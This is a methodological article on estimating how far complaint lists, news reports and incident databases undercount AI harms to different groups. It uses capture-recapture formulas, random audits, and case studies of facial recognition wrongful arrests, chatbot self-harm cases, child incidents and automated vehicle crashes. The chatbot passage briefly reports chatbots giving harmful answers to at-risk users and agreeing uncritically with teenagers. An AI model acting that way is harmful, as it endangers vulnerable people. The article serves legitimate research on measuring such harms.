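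Shanmugam and colleagues applied the method to women in two sets of emergency department records, one from a Boston-area hospital and one from a national sample of 33.1 million visits. They estimated that partner violence was 2.4 to 2.7 times as common among patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, as among other patients. In the national sample, its estimated prevalence was about 18 percent lower among white patients than non-white patients. Estimated prevalence also fell as local income rose, which agrees with earlier research, whereas the uncorrected diagnoses showed no consistent relationship with income.

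#### Why the assumption fits AI harms badly

In the example, doctors recorded twice as many cases in A as in B among patients with the same injuries. The model had to attribute the whole difference to diagnosis because it assumes that people with the same features have the same risk. But when people accuse an AI system of discrimination, they usually mean that it treats people with the same features differently.

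Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects members of B twice as often as members of A with identical finances. Suppose also that the groups' finances are alike overall and that 10 percent of victims in each group complain. B's members will then file twice as many complaints as A's at every level of income and debt. The method would give the result that B's victims are twice as likely to complain and that the groups suffer equally, whereas the raw complaint counts would have given the correct ratio of harm.

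Shanmugam and colleagues provide two checks, but neither would reveal this mistake. One compares the model with a more flexible one, and the other compares its predicted diagnosis rates with the actual rates in each group. If B's risk is exactly double throughout, the model fits the data perfectly and passes both checks.

They do show that the estimate is too low under one plausible violation. If the group that suffers more also has α times the other group's risk among people with the same features, the method returns the true ratio divided by α. They conclude that a group the method identifies as worse off really is worse off, but this doesn't follow when α is larger than the true ratio. For example, if B has twice A's risk among people with the same features, but B's members have safer features on average, B might suffer 1.4 times as much harm as A. The method would then estimate a ratio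 of 0.7 and wrongly identify A as worse off.

The model's other assumptions are also doubtful here. It assumes that every true case within a group is equally likely to be diagnosed, but journalists and complainants are more likely to report serious harms. It also assumes that there are no false diagnoses. Finally, it needs records of people with no recorded harm, which a lender or a chatbot company has but incident databases don't.

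An earlier version of the work, *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021), comes closer to AI harms. It applied the method to 400,000 comments on news sites and estimated that toxicity was most common in comments that mentioned transgender, Black, Muslim or gay people. The estimate relies on the assumption that comments with the same features are equally likely to be toxic whichever group they mention. This assumption can fail because a remark about where someone "really" comes from, for example, may be more likely to be toxic when it refers to one group than to another.

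The method is more useful when a disparity comes from how people use a system. If members of group B ask a chatbot more medical questions, and wrong medical answers are equally likely for everyone, the method can separate B's greater risk from its different reporting rate.

### A random audit as the second source

An analyst who can't find two independent lists of incidents can create one by having reviewers check a random sample of the system's interactions. Because the sample is random, whether an interaction is selected doesn't depend on whether anyone complained about it. For each group, the share of incidents found in the sample that also appear on the complaint list estimates the fraction of that group's incidents that the list includes.

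Lyles, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics*, call such a sample an "anchor stream". They had in mind places like retirement communities, where residents who feel ill or worried come forward for COVID-19 tests and others don't. Staff would test a random sample of residents as well. The estimated number of cases is

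> total = cases on the list + (sampled cases not on the list ÷ share of the population sampled)

Suppose complaints include 150 of B's incidents. Reviewers check 10 percent of B's interactions and find 100 incidents, 15 of which are among the complaints. The complaints therefore cover 15 percent of incidents. Scaling up the 85 unreported incidents and adding the 150 reported ones gives a total of 150 + 85 ÷ 0.1 = 1,000. This estimate doesn't depend on why people complained or whether journalists prompted them. The sample also includes harms that could never have reached a complaint list or a newspaper, provided reviewers can recognise them.

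Lyles and colleagues set four conditions. Staff must wait until voluntary testing has closed to tell people they were selected, because a notice might change who comes forward. They must also link results to individuals, few people may refuse, and the test must be accurate. For an AI audit, the first condition means that reviewers should not contact users or publish examples until the complaint list for the period is complete.

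#### A trial with cancer records

*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used the design to check hospital reports of breast cancer recurrence in Atlanta. The reports listed 83 recurrences among 1,029 patients. Reviewers read the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 recurrences, 14 of which were in the reports. The reports therefore captured about 45 percent of recurrences, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 29 to 62 percent.

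The audit also showed that three of the 17 listed patients in the sample had not had a recurrence. After correcting for such errors, Ge and colleagues estimated 156 recurrences (119 to 199). The ordinary two-list formula, which assumes every listed case is genuine, gave 178. A complaint list needs the same correction if some complaints are mistaken.

The sample alone gave a similar total of 160, with a wider interval of 113 to 206. The list adds more precision when it covers a larger share of cases. In simulations by Lyles and colleagues where the list held about 55 percent of cases, it typically cut the standard error by around 30 percent. A complaint list that held 1 percent of AI incidents would cut the standard error by about half a percent.

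*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) develops more precise intervals for case counts estimated from lists that record only positive cases, as incident lists do. The gain comes from accounting for the part of a limited population that reviewers have already checked. It would help with an audit of 200 out of 1,000 tenant screenings, but hardly at all with an audit of a million out of several billion chatbot messages.

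Some public bodies already run scheduled inspections, and the results could provide a second source at little extra cost. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) combines 9.6 million reports from New York residents with about a million city inspection ratings, and leaves out inspections triggered by a resident's report. Using an AI regulator's audits in this way would likewise mean leaving out any that complaints or news stories had prompted.

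#### What an audit would cost

Serious AI harms are rare in most systems, so a random sample is almost entirely harmless interactions. If one interaction in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers who check a million will find about 100 incidents. At one minute per interaction, the review takes almost 17,000 hours, or about 167 hours per incident found.

The sample sizes from the two-source test give an 80 percent chance of reaching each conclusion. The table converts them into the number of interactions to review and adds a list with very low coverage. It assumes that two groups use the system equally and suffer harm at the same rate.

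| Conclusion about the complaint list | Audit incidents per group | Interactions reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage differs, when it is 30% and 15% | 121 | 2.4 million |
| Coverage differs, when it is 30% and 20% | 293 | 5.9 million |
| Coverage differs by less than 5 points, when it is 30% in both | 1,440 | 29 million |
| Coverage differs, when it is 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 | 93 million |

The last row may be the most realistic, since people probably complain about only a small fraction of AI harms. But an analyst with a random audit doesn't need the complaint list to compare harm, because the audit measures each group's harm rate directly. Auditing about two million interactions would be enough to detect a rate 50 percent higher in one group. The measured coverage is useful mainly for correcting complaint data from other periods, or for setting b, the limit on over-reporting that Dai and colleagues'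 bound requires.

Screening can reduce the number of reviews needed. Suppose software flags 1 percent of a million interactions, and those 10,000 contain 80 of the 100 harmful ones. The company reviews all of them, plus a random tenth of the other 990,000. It will find about 82 incidents in 109,000 reviews. Because only a tenth of the unflagged interactions were reviewed, each of the two incidents found there counts as ten, which gives the correct total of 100. Skipping the unflagged interactions would require even fewer reviews, but if the software is worse at spotting harms in B's dialect, the audit would undercount harms to B, which is the bias it was supposed to measure.

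### Errors in review

When harm is rare, most of the interactions flagged by even a very good reviewer will be harmless. Suppose 100 of a million interactions are harmful, and a reviewer catches 90 percent of those but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless interactions. The reviewer will flag 90 real incidents and about 1,000 false ones. If complaints cover 30 percent of real incidents, 27 of the roughly 1,090 flagged interactions will match a complaint, and coverage will appear to be 2.5 percent. If the reviewer raises more false alarms about one group's conversations, that group's coverage will look lower than other groups' even when the true rates are equal.

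*Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) uses the test manufacturer's error rates to correct an anchor stream for an imperfect test. This is risky when harms are rare. In the example above, an analyst who assumed a false-alarm rate of 0.11 percent instead of 0.10 percent would estimate a negative number of incidents. Reviewing the 1,090 flagged interactions a second time, more carefully, is safer and adds little to the cost.

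Missed incidents matter less if reviewers miss them at random, because the incidents they do find still give the right coverage. However, reviewers may well miss the same subtle harms that users fail to notice, which would make the complaint list seem more complete than it is. A transcript also can't show what happened after a user followed bad medical advice, and a reviewer usually can't tell from one refused loan that the model was biased.

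### Surveys and the limits of memory

A random survey can find harms that leave no trace in a company's logs, and it can include people who never had an account. Researchers who study partner violence rely on surveys for a similar reason. *Measurement innovation for sensitive behaviours* notes that police, medical and service records badly undercount partner violence. Interviewers can also ask respondents whether they complained and to whom, as in Anderson's fraud surveys, so the same survey can estimate both harm and coverage.

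Answers depend heavily on how interviewers ask. *Assessing methodological differences in estimating exposure to intimate-partner violence against women* compares five surveys and two administrative datasets from Brazil. National estimates of physical violence ranged from 0.4 to 13.0 percent across sources and age groups. Differences in questionnaires, interview settings and recall periods may explain much of this variation. Groups can also differ in what they disclose. According to *Using machine learning to estimate the incidence rate of intimate partner violence*, women in the United States under-report partner violence in surveys by roughly half, and men are more likely than women to under-report it.

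Random selection makes the choice of respondents independent of the complaint list, but their answers may still depend on whether they complained. Suppose 30 of 100 victims complained. If 27 of those 30 tell an interviewer about the harm but only 35 of the other 70 do, the survey estimate of coverage will be 44 percent instead of 30. A survey also can't count harms that the victims never noticed.

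### Recording who was harmed

An audit can't compare groups unless someone records which group each person belongs to. Chat logs rarely include a user's race, religion or disability, and European data protection law allows companies to process such information only under specific exceptions. Companies may also let users opt out of human review of their conversations. If members of one group opt out more often, the sample is no longer random.

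Guessing group membership from names or writing style makes a gap in reporting rates harder to detect. Suppose an audit finds equal numbers of incidents in two groups, and complaints cover 30 percent of the incidents in one group and 15 percent in the other. If the guess is wrong for a fifth of the people in each group, measured coverage is 27 and 18 percent. Detecting that smaller gap takes about 336 incidents per group instead of 121, which nearly triples the cost of the audit.

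To compare coverage, a company needs to know group membership only for the people in the incidents that reviewers found, about 100 in an audit of a million interactions. An outside researcher could ask them after the complaint list has closed and give the company only the totals. To compare harm rates, the researcher would also need each group's share of all interactions, and could estimate it by surveying the users from a few thousand randomly sampled interactions. Some people will refuse to answer, and with only 100 incidents, 20 refusals from one group could hide a real gap or create a false one.

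## Applying the test to AI incident records

Few outside analysts can audit a company's interactions, so most would have to run the two-source test on public incident records. They would first have to work out which entries describe the same event and which group each victim belongs to.

### Matching entries across databases

The main databases define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, which the OECD monitor classes as hazards. The AIAAIC Repository also includes controversies, such as a report that Adobe trained its image generator on competitors' images. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) merged records of 499 incidents but left out the OECD monitor because its definition is broader and its selection is automated.

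Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository share only six fields: an ID number, a title, a description, a date, and the system's developer and deployer. Only the AI Incident Database has a field for the harmed parties, and only AIAAIC has one for the country. An analyst matching incidents by victim or place therefore has to read the underlying articles.

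Missed matches can create a false disparity. Suppose groups A and B have identical records, each with 200 incidents in the news, 300 in complaints and 60 in both. The estimated total for each is 1,000. If the analyst misses a quarter of A's matches, A's overlap falls to 45 and its estimated total becomes

> 200 × 300 ÷ 45 = 1,333

Complaints now seem to cover 22.5 percent of A's incidents instead of 30 percent, so A looks under-covered. The corrected ratio of A to B rises from 1.0 to 1.33. The gap in coverage could still be chance (p ≈ 0.09), but with twice as many incidents it would be significant (p ≈ 0.02). If the sources are independent,

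> estimated total = true total ÷ share of true matches found

so the error cancels out of the ratio only if the analyst misses the same share of matches in both groups.

Names and dates can be unreliable for matching records across sources. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* is about Richard Dillon, whom police arrested in 2023. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, list the same man as Robert Dillion, arrested in August 2024, and spell his surname Dillon further down the page. They also list Randal Quran Reid, whom Georgia police arrested on a Louisiana warrant, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 815* names him as Quran Reid and places the arrest in Louisiana. Such errors are probably more common for people whose names have several parts or more than one English spelling, so the share of missed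 matches could easily differ by ethnicity.

Loose matching has the opposite effect. If the analyst finds all 60 of A's true matches but also links 15 unrelated pairs, the overlap rises to 75 and the estimated total falls to 800. The safest approach is to match the data under both a strict and a loose rule, without looking at the victims' group, and report both results.

#### Split and bundled entries

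Dillon's lawsuit came almost two years after his arrest, outside the OECD monitor's four-day window, so articles about it could easily have become a second entry. If such duplicates turned 200 news events into 260 entries without adding any matches to complaints, the estimated total would rise from 1,000 to 1,300. A group whose cases lead to long court battles would therefore seem to suffer more harm.

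The AI Incident Database has the opposite problem, because some of its entries combine many victims. Incident 815 is a "collective" entry on police use of facial recognition across the United States. It covers Reid and Francisco Arteaga, who each also have a separate entry. Incident 896 covers at least eight wrongly arrested people. An analyst who counts entries would count Reid twice and everyone in Incident 896 as one person. Splitting these entries would let the analyst count each person once, which again means reading the articles.

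### Finding out who was harmed

None of the fields that Agarwal and Nene list for the two databases records race, sex or age. The AI Incident Database's field for harmed parties is free text, and in Incident 815 it lists Reid and Arteaga alongside "General public" and "Privacy". The OECD says that a language model fills in the affected stakeholders in its monitor from three articles per event. Li and colleagues coded victims by their relation to the system, such as end user or community. To compare racial groups, an analyst has to look for each victim's race in the articles, which often don't mention it.

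Dropping incidents without a race label distorts the test. Suppose that A and B again have identical records, but each source gives the victim's race in half of A's incidents and 90 percent of B's. An incident that appears in both sources has two chances of getting a label, so 75 percent of A's matched incidents have one, compared with 50 percent of its unmatched incidents. Complaints seem to cover 39 percent of A's news incidents (45 of 115) and 32 percent of B's (59 of 185), when the true figure is 30 percent for both. The estimated totals are about 420 for A and 860 for B, and the difference comes entirely from the missing labels.

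#### Guessing from names or places

Yu and Wessler's list of wrongful arrests shows why guessing race from surnames is risky. It includes Robert Williams, who is Black, and Kimberlee Williams, who is white. A method based on surnames would give both the same probability of being Black.

Locations are no more useful in these cases. Raval could use zip codes because the companies' customer lists included the victims' addresses, but articles about a wrongful arrest usually focus on the police department that sought the warrant, which may be far from the victim's home. Kimberlee Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, where police wanted her for bank fraud. Dillon lived more than 300 miles from Jacksonville Beach.

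Even random errors in guessing each incident's group can reverse the result if the analyst guesses before matching. Suppose the guess is wrong for a fifth of each group in the original example. If the analyst matches the incidents first and then gives each one a single label, the gap in coverage shrinks, as in the audit example, but both estimated totals stay at 1,000.

If the analyst instead labels the two lists separately and looks for matches only within each group, about a third of the matches are lost because the lists label the same incident differently. The estimated totals become 1,364 for A and 1,667 for B, so B seems to suffer 22 percent more harm. The analyst should therefore match the records before labelling them.

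### Two databases that share the same news

The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository are not independent, because AIAAIC contributes to the database. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the database's 657 incidents by May 2024, and that four named people had submitted about half. The most common sources were *The Guardian*, *The Verge* and *The New York Times*. Stories in outlets that large are likely to reach the OECD monitor too, while those in a small local paper may reach neither database.

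In January 2025, *The Washington Post* published an investigation of eight wrongful arrests. Incident 896 and OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) are both based on it. An analyst who matched these entries would count an overlap, but the overlap would only show that both databases had included the same investigation. It would not indicate how many wrongful arrests the press had missed.

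Comparing the two databases can still test one of the six filters, the step from a published report to a database entry. An analyst can take the stories in the OECD monitor and check whether contributors to the AI Incident Database added the same share of them for both groups.

### How many incidents are left

An analyst needs about 293 news incidents per group to detect a difference between 30 and 20 percent coverage. If a minority accounts for 13 percent of recorded incidents, getting 293 from that group takes about 2,250 labelled incidents. The AI Incident Database holds fewer than that, even counting entries with no identifiable victim.

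The numbers are much smaller for any single type of harm, and pooling different types creates the dependence described earlier. With eight incidents per group, a two-sided Fisher's exact test can detect only a very large gap. If none of one group's incidents appeared in the second source, at least five of the other group's would have to appear there for the difference to be statistically significant.

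### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

Police use facial recognition to compare an image of a suspect with a database of photos. If the software returns the wrong person and officers don't check further, they may arrest someone who was nowhere near the crime. Several organisations have counted such arrests in the United States.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents some of the victims, keeps the best-known list. When Porcha Woodruff sued Detroit in 2023, the ACLU described her as the sixth known victim and said all six were Black. In January 2024, the ACLU (2024) still described every publicly known victim as Black. The proportion who were Black then fell, according to Biometric Update's *ACLU takes aim at police use of FRT* and Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025), which reports the *Post*'s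 findings.

| Count | People | Black |
|---|---|---|
| ACLU, 2023 | 6 | 6 |
| Biometric Update, August 2024 | 7 | 6 |
| *Washington Post*, January 2025 | 8 | 7 |
| Yu and Wessler, by April 2026 | 14 | "most" |

Yu and Wessler, who work at the ACLU, don't give each person's race in their list. Other sources add more names. The *Post*'s article, as the AI Incident Database reproduces it, includes Jason Vernau of Miami, who is not on the ACLU's list. Prosecutors told Action News Jax that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office's software had pointed to the wrong suspect in two cases, those of Dillon and a man named Richardson. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) adds Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested for check fraud in 2024.

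Together, these sources name 17 people:

| Source | Names | Race |
|---|---|---|
| *Post* and ACLU list | Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks, Randal Quran Reid, Alonzo Sawyer, Robert Williams, Porcha Woodruff | Black |
| *Post* and ACLU list | Christopher Gatlin | not given |
| *Post* only | Jason Vernau | not given |
| ACLU list only | Robert Dillon, Kimberlee Williams | white |
| ACLU list only | Beau Burgess, Jason Killinger, Angela Lipps, Javier Lorenzano-Nunez, Trevis Williams | not given |
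| Neither | Alain Vizcay Osorio, Richardson | not given |

At least six of the 17 have sued: Robert Williams, Woodruff, Reid, Dillon, Osorio and Lipps. Three of the six are Black and one is white. Lipps spent six months in jail, according to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026).

The total depends on the definition. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* calls Dillon the fifteenth victim. News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police JSO after AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that Dillon's lawyers count more than two dozen since 2019. Incident 815 describes Arteaga as another victim, wrongly detained for four years, but he is not on the ACLU's list.

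#### What the overlap can show

The *Post* could not have included arrests that happened after it published, so a fair comparison stops at the end of 2024. The ACLU's list has 11 arrests up to then, the *Post*'s has eight, and seven are on both. The two-source formula gives 8 × 11 ÷ 7, or about 12.6 wrongful arrests. That estimate is too low, because the two lists contain 12 different people and Osorio, who is on neither, makes 13. A positive link between the lists would lower the estimate, and one is likely because the ACLU compiled its list more than a year after the *Post*'s investigation and could draw on it.

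The *Post* included all six people on the ACLU's list whom these sources identify as Black and neither of the two they identify as white (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.036). An analyst might conclude that the press finds Black victims more easily, and that part of the racial disparity comes from reporting.

That conclusion isn't reliable, because the race labels depend on the outcome. The sources give the race of those six because their cases were already well known by 2023, so the *Post* was almost certain to include them. Three of the 11 victims have no race label. If all three are Black, the *Post* included seven of nine Black victims and the p-value rises to 0.11.

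Neither list can include people who don't know that facial recognition led to their arrest. Incident 815 summarises the *Post*'s findings on Miami, where police ran 2,500 searches that led to at least 186 arrests, and told fewer than 7 percent of defendants about the technology. Police in Maryland didn't tell the court they had used facial recognition when they sought a warrant for Kimberlee Williams. The ACLU added her case to its list nearly five years after her arrest. If police or defence lawyers disclose the technology more often for one racial group, comparing these lists won't reveal the difference.

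#### What the counts suggest anyway

The tipping point is more informative here than the overlap. If "most" of the ACLU's 14 known wrongful arrests means at least eight were of Black people, at most six were of anyone else. Black people make up about 13 percent of the US population, so their rate of known wrongful arrests per resident is at least 8.9 times everyone else's (8 ÷ 6 × 87 ÷ 13). For reporting to explain that whole gap, coverage of Black victims would have to be about nine times as high as coverage of other victims. Raval's most extreme fraud case had a reporting gap of about eight times, with Black areas complaining less.

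With so few cases, the 95 percent interval around 8.9 runs from about 2.7 to 31, and a coverage gap of 2.7 is much easier to believe than one of 8.9. A real disparity per resident still seems likely, but it would not show that the software is worse at recognising Black faces, because police may also run more searches on Black suspects. According to Biometric Update, most algorithms have shown bias in US government tests, but the top-ranked ones now show very small differences.

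### Chatbots and self-harm

In the chatbot study by Mengesha and colleagues, both matching AI Incident Database entries from 2024 are about individual suicides. Of the 12 from 2025, six are about individual people and three are about safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers. The other three are composite reports: a warning from the American Psychological Association, an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of chatbot personas that promote harm.

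A language model estimated how many harms each entry covered. The estimated total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of the OpenAI statement and the persona assessment. An analyst can't match either report to a victim or assign it to a group. The OpenAI statement is also a developer disclosure that reached the database through the news, so an analyst who used OpenAI's disclosures as a second source would find the statement in both sources.

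The OECD monitor had more entries but fewer individual cases. Mengesha and colleagues found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite reports, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

That leaves six individual cases in one database and three in the other for 2025. The two-source formula gives a total of six cases if all three also appear in the first database, nine if only two do, and 18 if only one does. A single disagreement about whether two articles describe the same person could therefore double the estimate.

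We can learn almost nothing from these totals about the 4 million harmful conversations that Mengesha and colleagues estimate for the same year. Most did not lead to a death or a lawsuit, so almost all had no real chance of reaching the news.

#### Teenagers and adults

Most of the high-profile suicides involve teenagers, so an analyst may want to know whether chatbots harm teenagers more than adults. Surveys that Mengesha and colleagues cite give a rough idea of each group's exposure. In 2025, 12 percent of US teenagers regularly used AI companions for emotional support, and 35 percent of adults aged 18 to 49 used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. The survey questions differed, but the results do not suggest that teenagers use chatbots this way more than adults do.

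Greater use therefore seems unlikely to explain the large number of teenage cases. Chatbots may be more dangerous for teenagers, who are drawn to companion apps that agree with whatever they say. But a teenager's parents may also be more likely than an adult's relatives to search the phone, find the messages and sue, and editors may cover a child's death more extensively. Six cases are far too few to separate these explanations.

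Mengesha and colleagues conclude that studying harms this private requires surveys and data from the companies. A company could review a random sample of conversations from accounts whose users have stated their age, although many teenagers give a false one.

### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compiles 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed or could have harmed someone under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The published dataset can't be used for the two-source test, although it seems large enough.

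One reason is that Jiao and colleagues removed duplicates, as most researchers who combine databases do. Each incident now belongs to only one source, so the overlap is gone. To recover it, an analyst would have to return to the original databases and match the entries again. Even then, all three databases draw mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting.

Jiao and colleagues also did not code the country, the reporting channel, or whether the victim was a user of the system, someone it depicted or a caregiver. Without these fields, an analyst can't compare girls with boys, or children who used a system with children who did not. The second comparison matters because many of the worst cases involve children who were not users. In Almendralejo, Spain, for example, students used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates.

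Every record in the dataset comes through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none contains a child's own account. Young children rarely contact any of these sources themselves, so an adult has to notice the harm and act on it. If parents in one group have less time, speak less English or trust the authorities less, incidents involving their children may never reach any source.

Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the incidents, about a third. Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that these harms are more common than emotional dependence on a chatbot, which builds up privately and rarely produces an event to report. Comparisons between groups of children need the same caution. If girls more often suffer harms that produce an image and a police case, and boys more often suffer harms that build up slowly, girls' share of all harm will look larger in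 the records than it is.

Jiao and colleagues recommend requiring companies to disclose incidents with details such as the child's age band and whether the child used the system. They also suggest that future datasets record the reporting channel. Both changes would help an analyst run the test, as long as whoever merges the databases keeps the duplicates.

### Crash reports as a test bed

Crash reports for automated vehicles avoid several of these problems. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. These include crashes in which a pedestrian was hit, an airbag went off or someone was taken to hospital. Companies must report them even if nobody complains and no journalist notices. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 crashes for 2024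 and 1,021 for 2025. Most involved property damage rather than injury.

On the form that NHTSA introduced in 2021, companies also report how they learned of the crash. They can select more than one source, including telematics (data that the car transmits automatically), a complaint or claim, the police and the media. Because cars transmit this data whether or not a victim complains, crashes known from telematics can serve as a check on the other sources, much like incidents from a random audit.

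An unticked media box doesn't mean that no story appeared, because a company that already has the car's data has little reason to look for news coverage. The analyst should therefore search the news separately and match stories to crashes by date and place. This should be easier than matching wrongful arrests, because a crash happens at one place and time.

The reports give locations but not the victims' race, so an analyst could compare neighbourhoods as Raval did, though a pedestrian may live elsewhere. Comparing pedestrians with vehicle occupants would require no guessing.

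There are nearly enough crashes for the test. If a fifth of the 1,558 crashes from 2024 and 2025 happened in mostly Black neighbourhoods, those neighbourhoods would have about 312, just above the 293 needed to distinguish 30 percent coverage from 20 percent. But newspapers probably ignore most minor crashes. If they cover 5 percent of crashes in one kind of neighbourhood and 2.5 percent in the other, the analyst needs about 900 crashes in each. Duplicates reduce the usable number further, because several companies may report the same crash and a company may file again when it learns more.

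Crash reporting can also be more complete at some companies than at others. Waymo accounts for 68 percent of the reports but only about 49 percent of the industry's miles, according to Mengesha and colleagues. That is about 2.2 times as many reports per mile as the other operators combined. Waymo's cars may crash more often or drive on busier streets, or the other companies may report a smaller share of their crashes. If the companies also operate in different neighbourhoods, the analyst should compare neighbourhoods within one company at a time.

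A successful test on crashes would show whether the press covers one kind of neighbourhood less than another when the harm is obvious to everyone involved. Researchers could not use the result to correct data on biased loan decisions or harmful chatbot conversations, because the victims may not know that anything went wrong.
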